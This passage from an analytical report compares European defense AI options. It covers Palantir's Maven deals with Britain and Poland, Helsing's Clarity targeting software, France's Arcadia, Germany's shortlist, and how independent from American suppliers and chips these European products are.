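**Britain**, by contrast, chose an American AI supplier for defense. The UK government announced a strategic partnership with Palantir in 2025, and a later defense contract was worth £240 million, according to Euronews. Defence Secretary John Healey said that AI would make the armed forces more effective. The government also had an industrial reason to choose Palantir, which promised to base its European defense business in London and help British startups enter the American market, with some of that help free.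 Few other buyers could expect such terms. Support within Britain is uneven. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is reportedly considering British alternatives for the health service's data platform, and the mayor of London blocked a £50 million police contract. Palantir went to court over that decision, then settled and paid its own legal costs.

### Poland's five-year contract

Poland signed a deal for Palantir's Maven on November 27, 2026, to support military decision-making with AI (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The deal is worth about $300 million over five years, or about $60 million a year, which is not far below what the NATO Innovation Fund can invest across all its member countries in an average year.

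Poland's location helps explain the purchase. The country borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, and from the first hour of a war it would want to share a picture of the battlefield with the American and NATO commands that already use Maven.

The defense minister's assurances concern encryption keys, servers and data. If Poland holds the keys and runs Maven on its own servers, it has good protection against American demands for data under the CLOUD Act, provided that it also controls what Palantir's engineers can see. It could also keep the system running for some time after a cutoff. But holding the keys and servers would not enable Poland to produce security fixes, override an American export restriction or stop Palantir from changing the product to suit the Pentagon.

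They also do little to hold down the price. Suppose that by 2031 an equally good competitor also charges $60 million a year, and that moving to it would cost Poland a one-time $75 million, a figure invented for this example. Spread over a second five-year contract, the move would cost $15 million a year, so Palantir could charge up to $75 million a year before Poland would save money by leaving.

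If the Dutch meet their target, a European alternative will exist in 2028, when the Polish contract will still have about three years to run. A right to leave the contract early, or to run a second system alongside Maven, would then be very valuable to Poland.

### Karp's reply to the critics

On the day Poland signed, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told European journalists that the continent's technological situation was deeply concerning. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Karp called officials who turn away from American technology reckless, and said those in charge of innovation policy either lacked competence or avoided difficult decisions. In an earlier interview with the German newspaper Bild, he compared Germany's refusal to consider Palantir to "conversations about witchcraft".

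Along with the insults, Karp makes an argument. He thinks Europe lacks an equivalent product because it failed to build a strong enough technology industry, and that refusing Palantir won't fix this but will leave soldiers with worse software while governments try to catch up. Since Palantir has proved its product in real wars, he thinks, officials are accepting a known military disadvantage to avoid a hypothetical political problem.

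Much of this is hard to dismiss, since even the German military expects its shortlisted European products to fall short of Palantir's. Karp has also made claims that are much harder to believe. In the summer, for example, he told shareholders that without Palantir, Europe would have "rampant terrorism" and results ten times worse. He gave no evidence for the figure, and he has an obvious commercial interest.

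The argument's weak point is that it treats American restrictions as hypothetical. Ukraine lost American intelligence in March 2025, and before that an American rule had limited its use of European missiles. The Next Web accepts that the technology works but finds that Karp's argument has not persuaded Berlin, because an excellent product can still be subject to a foreign government's orders. European officials therefore have to compare the chance of a war before a European system is ready with the chance that Washington restricts the American one when they need it. These risks are connected, since Washington would have most reason to restrict the software during a war whose conduct it disagreed with. Karp's case is strongest for a country like Poland, which might have to fight soon and expects to do so alongside American troops. It is much weaker for a domestic intelligence service choosing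 a database, where a somewhat slower European tool does less harm and the data are among the most sensitive a state has.

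## What European companies offer instead, from Helsing's founding to late 2026

Helsing, based in Munich, is Europe's most highly valued defense startup and the most prominent European challenger to Palantir. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in 2021 to supply democracies with AI software. It later built drones as well, and on November 11, 2026, it launched Clarity, a direct competitor to Maven. France is developing its own rival, Arcadia, and several other European companies sell or plan related products.

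### Helsing's argument

Helsing's statement of purpose, *Dedication To Mission*, calls defense "a software problem". The founders explained this at a press day in July 2025, which Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) covers in detail. Armies have traditionally bought complicated aircraft and vehicles and added software to support them. Reil and Scherf want to start with the sensors and the AI, then build simple hardware to carry them. They expect the advantage to go to the side that finds and strikes targets fastest.

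Scherf said Europe has to be sovereign in targeting, which he called "the absolute core domain in modern defence". Köhler argued that good AI research needs a great deal of computing power and that the EU spreads its funding too thinly because each country wants its own champion. He said small European firms would look competitive for a couple of years, until an American company with 10 to 1,000 times their resources overtook them. Reil said competing would cost "a couple of billion" and that Europe could no longer catch up after a delay of five to seven years.

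The claim about software is only partly convincing, because software can make each drone more useful but armies would still need a great many of them. In a full-scale war with Russia, Helsing expects the German army alone to use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day, or 120,000 in 60 days. If Russia destroyed 40% of the stores at the start, the army would need 200,000 in stock. Köhler's argument also presents a problem for buyers, because if Europe concentrated its money on a few champions, Helsing would probably be one of them, and armies could end up locked in to a European supplier.

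From the start, Helsing said it would sell only to liberal democracies (Munich Startup's *Helsing*). It has written guidelines for judging potential customers and an internal ethics process for difficult cases. Helsing set these rules itself and can change or drop them.

### From software to drones and back

Helsing's first large investor was Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify. He provided €100 million of a €102.5 million funding round in 2021 (Music Business Worldwide, *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*). The company originally planned to improve weapons that armies already had. It agreed to upgrade land systems with the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall (Shephard Media, *Rheinmetall joins Helsing to accelerate AI for land systems*). In June 2023 Germany chose Helsing and the Swedish company Saab to equip 15 Eurofighter jets for electronic warfare by 2028 (Helsing, 2023).

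Helsing unveiled the HX-2, an attack drone that flies into its target, in December 2024 and soon announced plans to supply 6,000 of them to Ukraine. Fiorenza reported in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* that the German armed forces had also ordered the HX-2. Helsing has since added an underwater glider, a larger combat drone and an air defense system.

Critics have complained that Helsing's drones are expensive and unreliable at the front. UNITED24 Media linked a planned German drone order in early 2026 to a 90% hit rate, but also mentioned speculation that some of the systems were effective only 30% of the time. Neither figure clearly applies to the HX-2 in combat, so they do little to settle the argument. On cost, Helsing points to a design with few, simple parts and a drone frame that workers can assemble in about 45 minutes. Ukrinform's *Combat AI from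 Europe* mentions media reports of an earlier plan to supply Ukraine with 4,000 attack drones, compared with 6,000 in the HX-2 plan. The increase suggests continuing demand, but the plans don't show how many drones arrived or how well they worked.

Helsing meanwhile kept developing software to connect sensors with weapons. British troops tested its Altra targeting software on NATO's eastern flank as part of the army's ASGARD project, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting*. In September 2025 Helsing agreed to link its products with Systematic's SitaWare command software. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing and Systematic join forces to deliver sovereign European AI drone swarms* says that more than 50 nations use SitaWare. The link would let SitaWare users draw up target lists, assign drones to targets and keep the airspace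 clear within a program they already know. Scherf told Breaking Defense (2025) that the partnership was a statement that "we can do this from Europe, for Europe, in a European way".

Investors have funded this expansion well before any proven sales of command software. They invested €600 million in Helsing in June 2025 at a valuation of €12 billion (Tech.eu's *Helsing raises €600M, more than doubling valuation to €12BN* (2025)). In 2026 they added $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. That round alone was larger than the NATO Innovation Fund's entire budget for 15 years.

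### How Clarity works

Helsing describes Clarity as software for military intelligence and targeting. By the company's account, it works as follows:

1. Clarity takes in everything a unit has access to: feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors, public sources, written reports, and data from the systems the unit already runs.
2. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that each carry out a specialized task, work through this material in parallel. Helsing trained the underlying models on real operational data, artificial data and simulations.
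3. The agents share one ontology, as Maven's applications do, and one store of evidence.
4. The software maps what it believes to be enemy equipment and positions, and shows the operator the chain of evidence behind each conclusion.
5. It puts an object forward as a target only if independent sources agree, its confidence is high and an operator confirms the finding.
6. The operator then chooses which targets to engage and authorizes each transfer of data to a weapon. Clarity prepares the information that the weapon needs.
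7. A log records every decision with the name of the person who made it.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that Clarity follows NATO standards and can connect to weapons from any manufacturer.

The rule about independent sources is sensible, but it works only if the software can identify which sources are independent. Suppose a drone image and a radio intercept each wrongly indicate a missile launcher one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. If the second source is a report by someone who looked at the same image, both could be wrong one time in ten. Staff reports often repeat one another without attribution, so this is a practical problem. Helsing has not published error rates that would show how well Clarity handles it.

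Helsing acknowledges a weakness in operator approval. In its ethics statement, the company writes that people's ability to scrutinize AI depends on their workload and fatigue, how reliable the AI seems, and the design of the screen. If Clarity put forward 120 targets an hour, a single operator would have 30 seconds for each. The log would record the operator's name but not whether they had time to think. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, asks how much of the responsibility for a mistake would fall on the operator.

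A company or customer could also drop the requirement for human approval. At the 2025 press day, Simon Brünjes, who led Helsing's land business, said it was technically possible for its drones to attack without human approval. Helsing had decided against this on moral grounds, partly to protect Ukrainian civilians. He added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question".

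### Has any army tested it?

Reports of the launch disagree on whether the German armed forces are already testing Clarity. The Munich Eye's *Helsing unveils AI platform for military real-time analysis* says they are, but cites only unspecified "reports". *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem* (Stenlund, 2026) relays a more precise account from the Financial Times: the technology has been tested in Ukraine, and Germany is expected to give Helsing and three or four other European companies initial contracts to try out their systems with its armed forces.

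The Financial Times version is more credible because it distinguishes past Ukrainian tests from future German ones and is consistent with what Helsing told other journalists. EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026) notes that the company named no military customer and no date for entering service. So Ukraine has tested at least some of the technology, while German trials of Clarity had probably not begun by the launch. "The technology" could mean earlier software or single components, and testing those would not show that the finished product can run a headquarters.

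Scherf says Helsing has invested hundreds of millions of euros and hundreds of engineer-years in the platform, and that it has been central to the company's work since 2021. If that is right, Clarity is older than its launch date suggests.

### Clarity beside Maven

| | Clarity | Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On servers the customer owns | On NATO's own servers for NATO; on servers in the US for some American commands |
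| Known military users | None disclosed | US forces, NATO and Ukraine; Poland has signed a contract |
| Record in war | Technology tested in Ukraine | Large-scale use in Ukraine and against Iran |
| Who develops it further | Helsing, in Europe | Palantir, an American company |

Customer-owned servers are therefore not an advantage over Maven as NATO runs it. Palantir repeats its kill-switch assurance in *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026) and adds that neither it nor anyone else can read a customer's data without the customer's instructions. The difference is who could order the developer to stop work. Washington can restrict what Palantir exports, but it has much less direct power over a German company unless the product contains American technology.

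Maven has a large lead in experience, but Helsing has hired some of that experience in its technology chief, Robert Fink, who helped build Palantir. He says Clarity was designed from the start for AI agents, whereas Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, before such agents were practical. The newer design may prove an advantage, but Palantir can also add agents to Maven, and it has many more users to learn from.

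Ukraine provides better evidence that an army can fight without depending on an American product for everything. Its defense ministry said in August 2025 that DELTA, Ukraine's own combat system, was in use at every level of its forces and helped target more than 2,000 enemy assets a day. But Ukraine still uses Maven to analyze the data that DELTA collects and distributes, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Німецька Helsing виходить на ринок військового софту та кидає виклик розробкам Пентагону* (2026). This division of labor suggests that European armies could replace parts of the American software.

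### Arcadia and the Franco-German declaration

Arcadia, the French military's AI-based command-and-control platform, is a government program rather than one company's product. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told the French Senate in June 2026 that it would meet NATO standards and be an alternative to Maven that could work alongside it. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French procurement agency, told Reuters that the agency planned to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and field a version by mid-2027 (The Jerusalem Post). Six months or so between those dates is a tight schedule, though French forces are already testing the software.

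In July 2026 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration to examine "a European sovereign digital backbone", which would combine satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data for commanders. The Next Web reports that the declaration names Arcadia as a starting point, along with unspecified "comparable German solutions". The declaration does not specify whose software the shared system would use.

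Internal German notes that Politico obtained in September explain why. According to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, German officials feared that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones. The notes list Arcadia's suppliers as Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, and class all four as French. That is an odd label for Airbus, since the German government owns about a tenth of it and it has large factories in Germany. The officials did not want Arcadia to hinder Germany's own platform, but accepted that the two systems would have to exchange information.

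Lahousse has given an assurance that Arcadia will have several suppliers, but this only partly addresses Germany's concerns. If the suppliers can replace one another, France will be less exposed to any one company's prices. But if all of them were French, the German armed forces would still depend on French decisions about updates and exports. A French cutoff seems less likely than an American one, because France and Germany share a border, a currency and most of their security interests. Even so, the German armed forces would have no more technical control over Arcadia than over Maven unless France gave them the source code and the right to change it.

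France also failed to win European money for the project. The European Commission had earmarked €3.3 million in grants, then decided that Arcadia did not meet the criteria for a defense project of common European interest. Losing so small a sum will not delay the software, and France may apply again, but the refusal weakens France's case that Arcadia is a European system rather than a French one that others may buy.

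### Germany's shortlist and the 80% figure

Germany wants to begin using its own AI-based platform for military data in 2027, and its shortlist of a handful of products does not include Palantir. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the shortlisted products would not match Palantir's capabilities but would be good enough, and should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year.

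That figure is one anonymous source's forecast of how well the products will meet Germany's needs, not how they will compare with Maven. The source, who is close to the process, thinks the gap is tolerable, but which needs would go unmet matters more than the percentage. If the ministry had 50 requirements and a product met 40 of them, the missing ten might be report templates that staff could do without for a year. They might also include exchanging targets with NATO headquarters that use Maven, and without that a German brigade could struggle to fight alongside its allies. The figure also doesn't show how long the last 20% would take, and the hardest parts of large software projects often come last. The planned trials would be much better evidence, particularly if the ministry gave every supplier the same data and published what each system missed.

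### ChapsVision, Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom

ChapsVision's ArgonOS has displaced Palantir more clearly than any other European product, though not in military operations. The French and German domestic intelligence agencies chose it to analyze large amounts of data. An intelligence analyst searching for links between suspects needs some of the same functions as an officer tracking a tank column, such as combining databases and controlling who may see what. The officer also needs live sensor feeds, military planning tools and connections to weapons. The two agencies' decisions are good evidence that governments trust ChapsVision with sensitive data, but they do little to show that ArgonOS could replace Maven.

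Rheinmetall also plans to compete, together with the telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom. The partnership makes sense in principle, since Rheinmetall knows armies and their vehicles and Deutsche Telekom runs networks and data centers. But their offering is still only a plan, even further than Clarity from use in a working headquarters, so armies cannot yet count on it.

### How European are the European products?

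Helsing advertises Clarity as European software under European control. Reil said in July 2025 that EU investors owned 80% of the company. Evertiq's *European defence tech startup Helsing raises €600 million* (2025) lists the American firms Lightspeed, Accel, General Catalyst and BDT & MSD Partners among the investors in that year's round. Even if all of the $1.8 billion raised in 2026 came from outside the EU, the new shares would make up only about a tenth of the company, and EU investors' stake would fall from 80% to roughly 72%. Minority shareholders cannot normally switch off a product, though they can influence a sale or a move abroad. Reil has ruled out selling Helsing to another company.

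American capital is just as common elsewhere in the industry. In June 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund invested in the German drone maker Stark alongside two American firms, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). Peter Thiel co-founded both Founders Fund and Palantir, so some of the same people may profit whether Europe buys from American or European suppliers.

American technology inside the products is a bigger concern than American shareholders. In 2023 Helsing, a German partner and IBM's German subsidiary won the contract for the AI infrastructure of the Future Combat Air System, a planned European fighter program (Rohde & Schwarz (2023)). Companies in Europe also train and run most of their large AI models on American-designed chips, above all Nvidia's. If Washington stopped exporting these chips, those already in an army's servers would keep working, but the army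 would have trouble expanding the system or replacing broken parts. Helsing says it develops Clarity's models in Europe, but it could still be using American chips and cloud services to do so.

Cloud services are easier to change than chips. Airbus, one of Arcadia's suppliers, has begun moving critical applications from Amazon's cloud to a French one. For language models, Europe has Mistral AI, which works with Helsing, supplies Arcadia and is one of the providers for NATO's Maven. A European army could probably replace its American platform, cloud and language model within a few years, but not its chips.

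Contract terms may protect a customer from its supplier better than the supplier's nationality does. *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (hartpunkt, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code of an operating system for combat aircraft missions. With the code, and the legal right to change it, Germany could hire another company to maintain the software if Helsing failed or raised its prices. That right would be of little use unless Germany also funded a team of engineers who understand the code. Helsing has not announced that Clarity's customers will get the same terms. They will control their data and the models installed on their servers, but that control does not include the ability to rewrite the program.

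European companies have an interest in how governments weigh all this. Scherf says that "a capability this critical must be sovereign", a rule that would shut out his largest competitor. Palantir warns that debates about sovereignty could leave Europe unprepared for current threats, and it would gain if governments ignored sovereignty. Neither company's interest makes its argument wrong, but a defense ministry would do well to ask both companies for a trial on its own data, published error rates, and the source code.
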